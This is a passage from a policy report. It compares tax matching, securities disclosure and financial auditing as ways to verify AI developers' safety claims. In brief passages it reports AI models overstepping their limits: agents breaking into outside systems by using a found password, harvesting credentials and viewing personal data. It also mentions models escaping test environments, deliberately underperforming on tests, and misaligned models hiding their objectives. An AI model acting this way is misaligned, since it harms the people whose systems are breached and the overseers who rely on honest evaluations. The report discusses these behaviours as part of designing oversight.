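The office that receives the reports has limited means of checking them. SB 53 directs it to review incident reports but gives it no power to inspect a model, order a test or demand the evidence behind a summary. California has since passed laws to certify independent AI auditors, with a registry due by January 2029, according to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Until independent audits begin, verification depends mostly on employees who come forward, the Attorney General's subpoenas and groups such as the Midas Project that read what companies publish.

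## How tax authorities check statements against other people's records

California officials who receive a frontier developer's risk summary have almost nothing to compare it with. Tax authorities would have the same problem if they relied on tax returns alone, because taxpayers save money by understating their income and officials can inspect only a small share of returns. Many countries have largely solved this problem for wages and bank interest through third-party reporting, which requires a third party, usually an employer or a bank, to report the same income separately.

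### How matching works

For example, an American employee earns $60,000 in wages and $900 in bank interest in one year. Early the next year, the employer and the bank each report what they paid on a form filed with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, and send the employee a copy. The employee then files a tax return that leaves out the interest. An IRS computer compares the return with the two forms and finds the missing $900.

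According to the IRS's *Topic no. 652, Notice of underreported income*, an examiner reviews the case and, if the discrepancy is real, sends the employee a letter showing both figures, who reported the missing income, and a proposed change to the tax. The employee has 30 days to agree or explain the difference. If the employee doesn't respond, the IRS sends a formal notice of deficiency and can then collect the tax unless the employee goes to court.

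The IRS receives roughly 3.5 billion of these third-party forms and found mismatches on about 25 million of the 150 million individual returns filed in 2017, according to Foodman CPAs & Advisors' *Understanding how IRS identifies and selects Individual Tax Returns*. It pursues far fewer mismatches than it finds. In fiscal 2025 it closed 987,460 matching cases and assessed an additional $5.9 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *Compliance presence*. It also used forms from employers and banks to work out what people who had filed no return owed.

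Employers have their own reason to report wages accurately, because wages are a business cost and understating them raises the employer's taxable profit. An employer and a worker can still agree to hide wages and share the tax they save, as in cash-in-hand work. This is hard to sustain in a company with hundreds of staff, because many people see the payroll and any of them can expose the arrangement.

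### Why audits alone deter so little

Economists usually analyse tax evasion with a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In its simplest form, the taxpayer is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average financial result matters. Let p be the chance that the authority detects the evasion and f the penalty as a share of the tax evaded. For each dollar of tax evaded, an undetected taxpayer gains a dollar. A taxpayer who gets caught has to pay that dollar after all and loses a further f. The expected gain is

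(1 − p) × 1 − p × f = 1 − p(1 + f)

so evasion pays whenever p(1 + f) is below 1. The American civil penalty for tax fraud is 75 percent. With f = 0.75, the chance of detection has to exceed 1/1.75, or about 57 percent, before evasion stops paying. With the 20 percent penalty that applies to ordinary negligence, it has to exceed 83 percent.

Audit rates are far below that. For the 2021 tax year, the IRS audited 0.9 percent of people with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, and 6.6 percent of those with $10 million or more. Even if every audit caught all evasion, a 6.6 percent chance of detection would deter a risk-neutral filer only if the penalty were about 14 times the tax. CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35% in FY 2025* cites a Treasury watchdog's finding that new audits of individual returns fell by 30 percent in a year, after large staff cuts.

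The average audit rate understates an evader's risk, because auditors pick suspicious returns. Many people are also honest, or more afraid of penalties than in the model. But even in the model, there is a simpler reason why most wage earners comply. Their employers have already reported their wages, so the chance of detection is close to 1, however few audits the authority carries out.

### Evidence from Denmark and the United States

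In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) tested whether Danes pay their taxes because they are honest or because they have few chances to cheat. Working with the Danish tax authority, they drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 people, thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest unaudited. The audits showed that people had failed to declare about 0.3 percent of the income that third parties reported and about 42 percent of the income that no third party reported. Overall evasion was around 2 percent, because third parties reported roughly 95 percent of all income.

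The following year, the researchers sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen employees. Both the letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income. Neither affected how much they declared of the income that third parties reported, which was already almost all of it. Having self-reported income predicted evasion much better than age, sex or marital status did. The 42 percent is probably too low, since even a thorough auditor will miss some cash payments.

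American figures show the same pattern. The table uses misreporting rates from audits of 2014 to 2016 returns and dollar amounts from the IRS's *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024).

| Who else reports the income | Examples | Share misreported | Projected income tax lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party, which also withholds tax | Wages | 1% | $9bn |
| A third party, without withholding | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% | $22bn |
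| Almost nobody | Sole traders, rent, farms | 55% | $179bn |

Matching does not explain all of the difference between 1 and 55 percent. Sole traders work out their own costs and make more honest mistakes, and people who want to evade tax may choose work that pays in cash. That choice could also affect the Danish results, because the study randomised the audits and not the type of income. But the effect is so large in both countries that these explanations are unlikely to account for most of it.

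Across all federal taxes, the IRS projected that people and companies failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022, about 15 percent of what they owed, and that it would eventually recover $90 billion of this. That leaves a net tax gap of $606 billion, still the latest official figure in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The projection assumes that people cheat as much as they did in 2014 to 2016, so it cannot show the effect of the staff cuts. For this reason, Johnson, who oversaw the 2022 projections at the IRS, used *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* to urge the agency to publish the overdue update.

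### How firms got around matching in Ecuador

Ecuador's tax authority began large-scale matching in 2011. Firms there must list what they bought from each supplier to deduct the cost, so the authority could add up a firm's sales from its customers' records. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the authority emailed to firms whose declared revenue was too low, asking them to correct their returns.

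Between 11 and 19 percent of firms did so, depending on the round. Some of the emails never arrived, but most firms seem to have ignored them. They had little to fear, because under Ecuadorian law the authority could prosecute a firm for not responding only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, which it couldn't afford to do.

The firms that responded were careful about how much they admitted. The first round of notices did not state the size of the discrepancy, and firms that raised their declared revenue added only 36 cents for each dollar the authority had found. In later rounds the notices gave the figure, and the amount rose to 93 cents. More than a third of the firms that filed corrections in those rounds matched the authority's number exactly. But firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for each extra dollar of revenue.

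One sample notice compared $255,300 of revenue in customers' records with $190,500 on the firm's return, a gap of $64,800. A firm with the average response would declare about $60,300 more in revenue and $57,900 more in costs, leaving only about $2,400 of extra profit to tax. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not check against suppliers' records. Some of those costs may have been real, since firms that hide revenue sometimes leave out costs too, to look small. The authority could not tell which costs were real without the expense of a full audit, which matching was supposed to avoid.

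### When governments withdraw reporting duties

Reporting duties also need lasting political support. In 2021 the US Congress ordered payment platforms such as PayPal to report anyone who received more than $600 a year for goods or services. The previous threshold was $20,000 and 200 transactions. The IRS postponed the change repeatedly, and in 2025 Congress restored the old threshold.

The Corporate Transparency Act, also from 2021, required most small American companies to tell the Treasury who ultimately owned or controlled them. Companies reported on themselves, but their filings would have given investigators a register to check against bank accounts and property records. Filing began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury used an interim rule to exempt every company formed in the United States, without waiting for Congress to change the law. Only foreign companies registered to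 do business there still had to file. If an AI reporting duty depends on an agency's rules, the agency could remove it just as quickly.

### Making advisers report tax schemes

Matching helps only with facts that somebody else already records. A company that moves a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country may report every dollar correctly, and the tax authority may still not know that the company is using a scheme, or that an adviser has sold the same scheme to fifty other companies. The United States and the European Union therefore require reports from advisers as well as clients.

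In the United States, reportable transactions include schemes that the IRS has listed as abusive, schemes that an adviser sells on condition that the client keeps them secret, and large losses (for a company, at least $10 million in one year). The adviser files a description of the scheme, receives a number for it and must pass that number on to clients, who report it on their own form. The adviser must also keep a list of clients and hand it over if the IRS asks, with a penalty of $10,000 a day for being late. An official who finds one client's form can therefore trace the adviser and then all the other clients. A client who doesn't report the scheme can still be exposed by the adviser, who faces separate penalties for staying silent.

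The EU directive known as DAC6, adopted in 2018, covers cross-border arrangements with certain "hallmarks", such as a fee that depends on the tax saved. Advisers generally have 30 days to report them, and member states share the reports with one another. Countries can exempt lawyers, who owe their clients secrecy, and the duty then passes to another adviser or to the client. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a requirement for exempt lawyers to tell other advisers that they must report.

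Under both systems, a report does not imply that anyone broke the law. This makes reporting easier to require, but cautious advisers may then flood officials with reports of harmless schemes, while aggressive advisers design schemes that avoid the listed features. The evidence that these rules reduce tax avoidance is much thinner than the evidence for matching.

### Who could report on AI developers

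An AI regulator that wanted to copy the employer's role would have four main candidates.

| Possible reporter | What it could report | What it usually can't see | Why it might protect the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | How many chips a developer rented, and for how long | What the model can do | It may own part of the developer |
| Chip seller | How many chips it sold, and to whom | What the buyer did with them | It wants the next order |
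| Outside evaluator | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Training compute, and any version it did not test | The developer grants access and often pays |
| Large customer | Failures and misuse in its own work | Training, and models used only inside the developer | It depends on the product and may dislike publicity |

Cloud providers come closest to the employer, because they already keep detailed billing records. Suppose a developer rents 33,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 × 10^6 seconds. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer achieves 40 percent of that speed in practice. Then

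training compute ≈ 33,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26

which is just above the American threshold. The provider knows the number of chips and days, but it may have to guess the 40 percent. If the true figure were 30 percent, the run would come to 7.7 × 10^25 operations and fall below the line. The provider may also be unable to tell how much of the time went on training and how much on answering users' questions. Its report would be good enough to show a regulator which companies to question, but it could not settle a close case.

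The companies that matter most are the hardest to cover this way. Google trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres, and Meta and xAI also run large data centres, so like sole traders they have nobody else to report on their work. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so a cloud provider that understates a customer's training run may protect its own investment. It also loses nothing by doing so, whereas an employer that understates wages pays more tax.

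Matching also requires two statements about the same fact. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state their training compute, so California would have nothing to compare with a cloud provider's report. The EU is closer, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the EU's threshold or of learning that it will. Even there, matching could run into the problem seen in Ecuador. If regulators could see only the compute for large training runs, developers would have a reason to get more of their improvements elsewhere, for example by using more compute when a model answers, as OpenAI did with o1.

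None of this would reveal whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they know and what they refuse to do. Only someone who tests the model can report on that, so outside evaluators are the most valuable reporters on the list, even though they depend on the developer. A law could reduce that dependence somewhat by making evaluators send their results to the regulator and the developer at the same time, much as an employer sends copies of a wage form to both the worker and the government. It could also borrow the idea of hallmarks by requiring a report whenever an evaluator sees certain warning signs, such as a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

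The victims of an accident have even less reason to protect a developer. If the law had required Hugging Face to tell the state about the attack by OpenAI's agents, officials would have had an account that did not come from OpenAI.

### Cloud and chip reporting in 2026

The reporting duties for cloud and chip companies come mostly from export controls and are meant to keep computing power from particular users. The US Commerce Department set conditions for selling certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must check its customers' identities so that unauthorised users can't reach the chips remotely. The exporter must describe those checks to the department and list any intended cloud customers in certain countries, including China, Cuba and Belarus (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).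 According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, if the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that the weights of models trained on the chips won't go to undisclosed users without permission.

This is loosely a form of third-party reporting, and it shows that governments can get chip sellers to collect information about how their customers' customers use computing power. But the reports cover foreign users and go to export officials, and nobody checks them against AI developers' safety frameworks in California or the EU.

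Earlier American plans went further. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, issued its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which warned cloud providers that helping a company based in most foreign countries to train a controlled model could involve them in an export violation. That May the bureau said it would not enforce certain new requirements in the rule, though Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that older licensing rules for companies with Chinese parents remain in force. A 2023 executive order would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the department had finished the necessary rules. The House of Representatives has since voted 369 to 22 for a bill that also concerns foreign access, in this case to restricted chips rented through the cloud,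 according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have created a domestic version. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to train one, and keep records that the Attorney General could demand. SB 53 does not include these requirements.

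## How securities law makes company statements costly to falsify

Investors rarely have an independent record to check a company's statements against. For example, no outsider files a report on whether a company's new drug is failing in trials or its largest customer is about to leave. American securities law deals with this by requiring companies to describe themselves in detail and by making false descriptions very expensive.

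### What companies must file

Congress passed two laws after the stock market crash of 1929. The first, the Securities Act of 1933, governs the sale of new shares. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that describes its business, accounts, managers and main risks. Buyers receive most of this as a prospectus. SEC staff can demand changes and hold up the sale until the document is complete, but they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying, so a company with a terrible business may still sell shares if it describes the business honestly.

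The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a public company to file an annual report with audited accounts and a shorter report after each of the other three quarters. The company must also report certain major events, such as a bankruptcy or the departure of its chief executive, within four business days.

In 2023 the SEC added material cyber incidents to that list. The four days start when the company decides the incident is material, and it may not unreasonably delay that decision. If a company finds intruders in its network on a Monday and concludes a week later that they stole most of its customers' data, the report is due that Friday. The item covers threats to the company's own systems and data, so if an AI company's agents broke into another organization's network, it would mainly apply to the victim, and only if the victim was a public company.

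The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. The act also created an overseer for auditors.

### When a fact is material

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The SEC's Regulation S-K also requires a long list of non-financial disclosures, many of them whether or not the information is material, as the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Optimizing the U.S. Public Company Disclosure Framework* (2026) points out.

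Materiality is harder to judge for events that may never happen. In 1977 and 1978 Basic Inc., an industrial company, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it had been talking to a buyer, Combustion Engineering. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold for less after the denials sued Basic, which argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected that rule and told courts to weigh the probability of an event against its magnitude. A merger is about the largest thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material even when they will probably fail.

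Suppose a company worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of an accident next year that would bankrupt it. The expected loss to shareholders is 0.01 × $200 billion, or $2 billion. A company that was certain to lose $2 billion next year would struggle to argue that investors didn't need to know. Courts do not apply the test as a formula or use a fixed threshold, but a low probability is a poor reason not to disclose a risk when the potential loss is large enough.

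However, the test measures importance to investors, so harm to other people counts only to the extent that it costs the company money. Suppose the accident is a biological attack that attackers planned with the help of the company's AI model, and it does $1 trillion of damage. If victims can trace the attack to the model, they sue the company into bankruptcy. If nobody can prove which model the attackers used, the company loses only $5 billion in sales as customers grow nervous.

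| | Victims trace the attack | Nobody traces it |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the public | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Loss to shareholders | $200bn | $5bn |
| Expected loss to shareholders at 1 percent | $2bn | $50m |
| As a share of the company's value | 1% | 0.025% |

The expected damage to the public is $10 billion in both cases, but in the second the company could plausibly call the risk immaterial. Even in the first, shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so they bear at most a fifth of the damage. Whether a risk is material also depends on the company's size. An expected loss of $2 billion is 1 percent of this company's value but only 0.05 percent of a company worth $4 trillion, so a specialist AI developer may have to disclose a risk that a much larger technology company can leave out.

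Liability can turn harm to outsiders into a loss for shareholders. *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), an opinion piece by a shareholder advocate, says Meta's investors warned the company for years about harmful and addictive content and are now bearing the cost of a $17 billion settlement.

### Liability for lies, half-truths and silence

The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, applies to any purchase or sale of securities, including shares in private companies. An investor who sues must prove that the company made a false or misleading statement of material fact, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the statement caused a loss. Investors in widely traded shares generally don't have to show that they read the statement, because *Basic* allowed courts to presume that they relied on the market price, which reflects what companies say publicly. An investor who never opened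 an annual report can therefore still recover money over a lie in it, which partly answers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objection that people don't read disclosures.

The 1933 Act is stricter about registration statements. Buyers don't have to prove intent, and the company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and believed the document was accurate. So before a sale, the banks question managers and read internal documents that ordinary investors can't see. AI disclosure laws include no similar liability or incentive to investigate.

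Securities law penalizes only some omissions. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that pure silence does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even when another rule required the company to speak. A statement that misleads because of what it leaves out does violate it. If an AI company tells investors that it tests every model for biological risks but leaves out that its newest model failed, it has probably misled them. If it says nothing about testing, investors would have a much weaker case under that rule. The 1933 Act is stricter and makes a company liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement.

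Critics of shareholder lawsuits point out that the company or its insurer usually pays, so current shareholders end up compensating former ones while the managers who lied keep their money. This is a good reason not to rely on corporate damages alone. Requiring executives to personally certify company reports, bringing SEC cases against individual executives and rewarding whistleblowers all reduce the problem but don't remove it.

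### Predictions and the safe harbour

Companies would say little about the future if they could be sued over every forecast that turned out wrong. In 1995 Congress therefore created a safe harbour from private lawsuits for forward-looking statements. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could change the outcome. Even without the warnings, the company is protected unless the investor proves that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

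The safe harbour does not bind the SEC, and it does not cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells shares to the public. It also does not protect statements about the present. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its social network, Google+, that had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let investors sue in 2021, reasoning that a warning that something could happen can mislead people if it has already happened. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

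An AI company therefore takes little legal risk in predicting that its next model will be well behaved, if it believes this and adds suitable warnings. It takes a much larger legal risk if it describes loss of control as only a possibility after its models have escaped a test environment.

### Boilerplate and small changes of wording

Because warnings about risks protect companies in court, lawyers add them freely, and many apply to almost any business. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), SEC Chairman Paul Atkins and the agency's head of corporate disclosure consider these "risk factors" too long and defensive and have suggested a standard set of baseline risks. When Atkins opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, he cited a Supreme Court warning about burying shareholders in an "avalanche" of immaterial information (The National Law Review's *SEC Launches Comprehensive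 Review to Reform Regulation S-K* (2026)).

Boilerplate can still be informative when it changes. *Lazy Prices*, a 2020 paper by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their earlier ones. Most companies reused their text with few changes, and those that rewrote it usually had bad news. An investor who bought shares in the companies whose reports changed least and bet against those whose reports changed most would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than standard models of risk predict. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

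Share prices barely moved when the altered reports came out, which is why the study's title calls them lazy. Professional investors had money at stake and could read the full text, yet they took months to react. Regulators should not assume that experts will quickly notice a weakened promise in an AI company's framework. But comparing versions of a framework is easy to automate, and SB 53 helps by requiring developers to publish any materially changed framework and justify the change.

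### Evidence on whether the rules helped investors

Early studies found little benefit from the federal rules. George Stigler (1964) compared new shares issued in the 1920s, before the rules, with those issued from 1949 to 1955. In both periods, the shares lost about a fifth of their value relative to the market in the first year. The later shares did better over longer periods, but Stigler concluded that investors had gained little from the rules. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that the same figures favoured regulation. The comparison is weak either way, because far more than securities law changed between the 1920s and the 1950s.

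George Benston (1973) used a better comparison group. About 62 percent of the New York Stock Exchange companies in the study had published their sales before the 1934 Act required it. If the new information was valuable, the shares of the other 38 percent should have behaved differently once the law applied, but Benston found no significant difference. However, most of these companies already published their profits, so the study tested the value of adding a sales figure to accounts that investors could already read.

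Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen (2006) studied Congress's 1964 extension of the reporting rules to larger companies whose shares traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. Over-the-counter companies had mostly been exempt until then. Between the law's first proposal and the date it took effect, shares in the most affected companies returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than those of similar exchange-listed companies, which already had to comply. They also gained about 3.5 percent in the weeks around each company's announcement that it had begun to comply. The gains probably came partly from managers running companies more in shareholders' interests, though the study could not measure how much was money that insiders would otherwise have taken.

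The costs of mandatory reporting are clearest for very small firms. In 1999 regulators began requiring companies quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, a market for shares in small companies, to file SEC reports or leave. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz (2005) found that more than 2,600 companies, about three-quarters of those that had not been filing, moved to a market that didn't require it. Shares in the companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. So did shares in companies that had been filing all along, perhaps because the market as a whole became more trustworthy.

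So disclosure rules seem to help most where companies are large and had been revealing little. Frontier developers fit that description, and they could easily afford a cost that drove out tiny firms. But all four studies measured benefits to investors, and none measured whether people outside the companies became safer.

### Cutbacks in 2025 and 2026

The SEC is now trying to scale back this system. In 2025 it stopped defending its climate disclosure rules in court and made it easier for companies to send shareholder claims to private arbitration, which has no jury and no public record. It proposed much larger changes in 2026.

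| Subject | Current rule | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Interim reports | Three quarterly reports a year | Companies may file one half-year report instead |
| Lighter disclosure | Mainly for smaller companies | Also for every company in its first five years, and for any with less than $2bn of publicly held shares |
| Climate | Rules adopted in 2024 but never in force | Rescind them |
| Executive pay | Detailed figures, usually for five executives | Focus mainly on the top two |
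| Shareholder proposals | Companies must put qualifying proposals to a vote | Leave the matter to state law |

The half-year option would partly reverse a change made in 1970, when the SEC replaced half-yearly reports with quarterly ones. Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*, expect many companies to keep publishing quarterly results anyway, at least at first, to stay in touch with investors. This is roughly what the theory of unraveling predicts for firms that would lose buyers for their shares if they stayed silent. They think smaller companies are more likely to stop. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them opposed (*200,000 Said No*, 2026). The plan was still a proposal in late November, when four Wharton professors argued that it overstated the benefits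 and understated the harms (Knowledge at Wharton, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, 2026).

The lighter rules for new companies would matter more for AI. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* (2026) reports that the share of companies entitled to lighter rules would rise from 51.9 to 80.7 percent. These companies would no longer have to include risk factors in their regular reports or have an auditor vouch for their internal financial controls. The SEC says the companies still under the full rules account for about 93.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares. But new companies would be exempt for five years whatever their size, so the exemption could cover the largest new AI companies.

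Atkins argues that lighter rules would persuade more companies to go public. The number of listed American companies has roughly halved since 1996, but Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa, in a study first circulated in 2019, attributed much of the fall in IPOs to earlier laws that made it easier to raise money privately. The existing rules didn't deter the two largest IPOs in history. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

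### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the risk sections in a set of technology IPO prospectuses and finds that Anthropic's is the longest, at about 69,800 words against 15,600 for Meta's. Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as computing contracts and debt. But Anthropic also warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

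Other passages are more specific, such as Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. California would probably not have required a report of these events, because SB 53's incident categories are narrow. But after the Alphabet case, a company that warned investors such behaviour might occur, without mentioning that it already had, would risk a lawsuit.

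The prospectus also covers the risks of using models inside the company, a subject that California keeps confidential. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, could undermine the company's own safety research. Anthropic added that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at hiding their objectives.

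These warnings describe what could go wrong but not how likely it is. Securities law doesn't require a company to attach a probability to a risk factor or to publish the tests behind it. Nolan notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Any figure in that range would put the risk far above the threshold for materiality, but a general warning satisfies the duty to disclose it about as well as a number does.

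Anthropic could owe far more for a false factual statement under securities law than under SB 53. Anthropic (2026) priced its offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. Suppose the prospectus had contained a false statement about safety tests, and the price fell to $60 when the truth came out. Buyers would have lost $23 × 980 million, or about $22.5 billion. The company could reduce its liability by proving that something else caused part of the fall, and most such cases settle for much less. But SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. Rule 10b-5 can also apply to false claims in a listed company's system card or safety framework if investors relied on them and lost money.

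OpenAI has fewer disclosure duties because it remains private, and it ruled out a 2026 IPO (The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026)). It can't legally lie to the investors who buy its shares, but it doesn't have to file annual reports or publish risk factors. A developer's duties under securities law therefore depend on how it raises money, which has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

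### Who would act on an AI risk statement

Investors study company filings because missing a fact can cost them money. That motive works well for risks that fall on the company, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer, but it can be counterproductive for catastrophic risk.

Suppose the $200 billion company could release its next model sooner by skipping some safety work. This would raise its value by 3 percent, or $6 billion, but add one percentage point to the chance of the $1 trillion disaster. Even if victims could trace the harm to the company, shareholders' expected loss would rise by only $2 billion, leaving them $4 billion better off, while the public's expected loss would rise by $10 billion. A fully informed shareholder who cared only about money would approve, and accurate disclosure might even raise the share price. Investors would have even less reason to price in the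 risk of extinction, since nobody who bet against the company could collect.

Some investors, such as pension funds, own shares in thousands of companies and would suffer from damage to all of them, so they have a financial reason to want one AI developer to be more careful. Insurers and lenders can charge more or demand safeguards when they read about new risks, though only for the losses they would bear. People with no money in the company can also use its filings. The advocacy groups that sued five developers, for example, cited Anthropic's prospectus.

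Pension funds would also need a way to act on what they read. Selling their shares passes the problem to another owner, so funds that want to change a company's conduct often propose a shareholder vote. Under the SEC's September 2026 plan, companies would have to publish these proposals only if state law required it, and no state currently does, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*.

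## Independent auditors and who chooses and pays them

Securities law makes a company pay for a false statement after someone exposes it. Auditors are supposed to find the falsehood earlier, by examining records that investors never see. Illinois, California and the White House have all turned to outside auditors to check what AI developers say about safety. They modeled this on the audit of company accounts, which has failed badly at times, usually because the company chose and paid its own auditor.

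### What a financial auditor does

American public companies must hire an outside accounting firm to audit their accounts every year. Suppose a furniture company reports $400 million in sales and $50 million of unsold stock. The auditor traces some of the sales to signed orders and bank payments, writes to customers to confirm what they owe, and visits warehouses to count sofas. Professional standards govern how much evidence the auditor needs and how it documents the work. The company must give the auditor access to its records. If the auditor can't get enough evidence, it must decline to give an opinion, which leaves the company in breach of its filing duties.

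Auditors can't check every transaction, so they examine the largest and most unusual ones individually and sample the rest. If 5 percent of a company's invoices are fake, the chance that a random sample of 60 misses all of them is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. If only one invoice in a thousand is fake, the chance is 0.999^60, or about 94 percent. Because samples often miss rare fraud, auditors also test the company's internal controls, such as a rule that the person who approves a payment can't be the one who sends it.

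The audit ends with a short opinion. A clean opinion means the auditor found the accounts fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. It does not cover whether the company is well run or worth buying. Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor as well as the company, and in either case they usually have to prove intent or recklessness.

### Why the client's money matters

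Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. If the auditor refuses to approve false accounts and the client finds someone more obliging, the auditor loses $10 million. If it approves them, there is a probability q that somebody discovers the fraud, and the auditor then loses L in damages, fines and other clients. An auditor that cares only about money will sign whenever

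q × L < $10 million

If a dishonest audit has a 5 percent chance of discovery, honesty is more profitable for the auditor only when discovery would cost it more than $200 million. Defenders of the system usually argue that a large accounting firm has far more than that to lose.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had billions of dollars to lose. Its client Enron paid it $52 million in 2000, including about $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. This was well under 1 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered a great deal to the Houston partners who ran the account. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its transactions,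 and Andersen took him off the Enron account.

Enron had used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating several years' profits by a total of nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy within weeks. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had meanwhile shredded large quantities of Enron documents. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, its clients left, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury had received faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The risk of losing the entire firm had not deterred the people making the decisions.

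### The 2002 reforms and their results

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling their audit clients many kinds of consulting, such as designing accounting systems that the auditors would later examine, and it limited a lead partner to five years on one client. Section 404 requires managers to assess the company's internal controls and, at larger companies, requires the auditor to give its own opinion on them.

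Under the act, companies still pay their auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) now oversees the auditors' work. The PCAOB is a non-profit body supervised by the SEC and funded by fees from public companies and brokers. It writes audit standards and can fine or ban audit firms. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and check files from individual audits to see whether the evidence supports the auditor's opinion.

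In a 2009 SEC survey, companies subject to the full internal-control requirements reported costs averaging $2.9 million a year before the agency relaxed its guidance in 2007 and $2.3 million afterwards. Peter Iliev (2010) compared small companies just above and just below the size at which Section 404 first applied. He found that those above it reported their profits more cautiously, but that the costs outweighed the benefits and reduced the companies' value. In 2010, Congress permanently exempted small companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls.

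The evidence for the inspections is better. Some countries, including China, long refused to let American inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) could compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies that inspectors could reach with those they couldn't. The auditors subject to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might not survive and to report weaknesses in its controls. By contrast, Roberta Romano (2005) reviewed 25 studies of whether consulting work made audits worse, and most found that it didn't. The conflict of interest that Congress banned may have been the most visible one, but less important than the one it left in place, which is that the client pays for its own audit.

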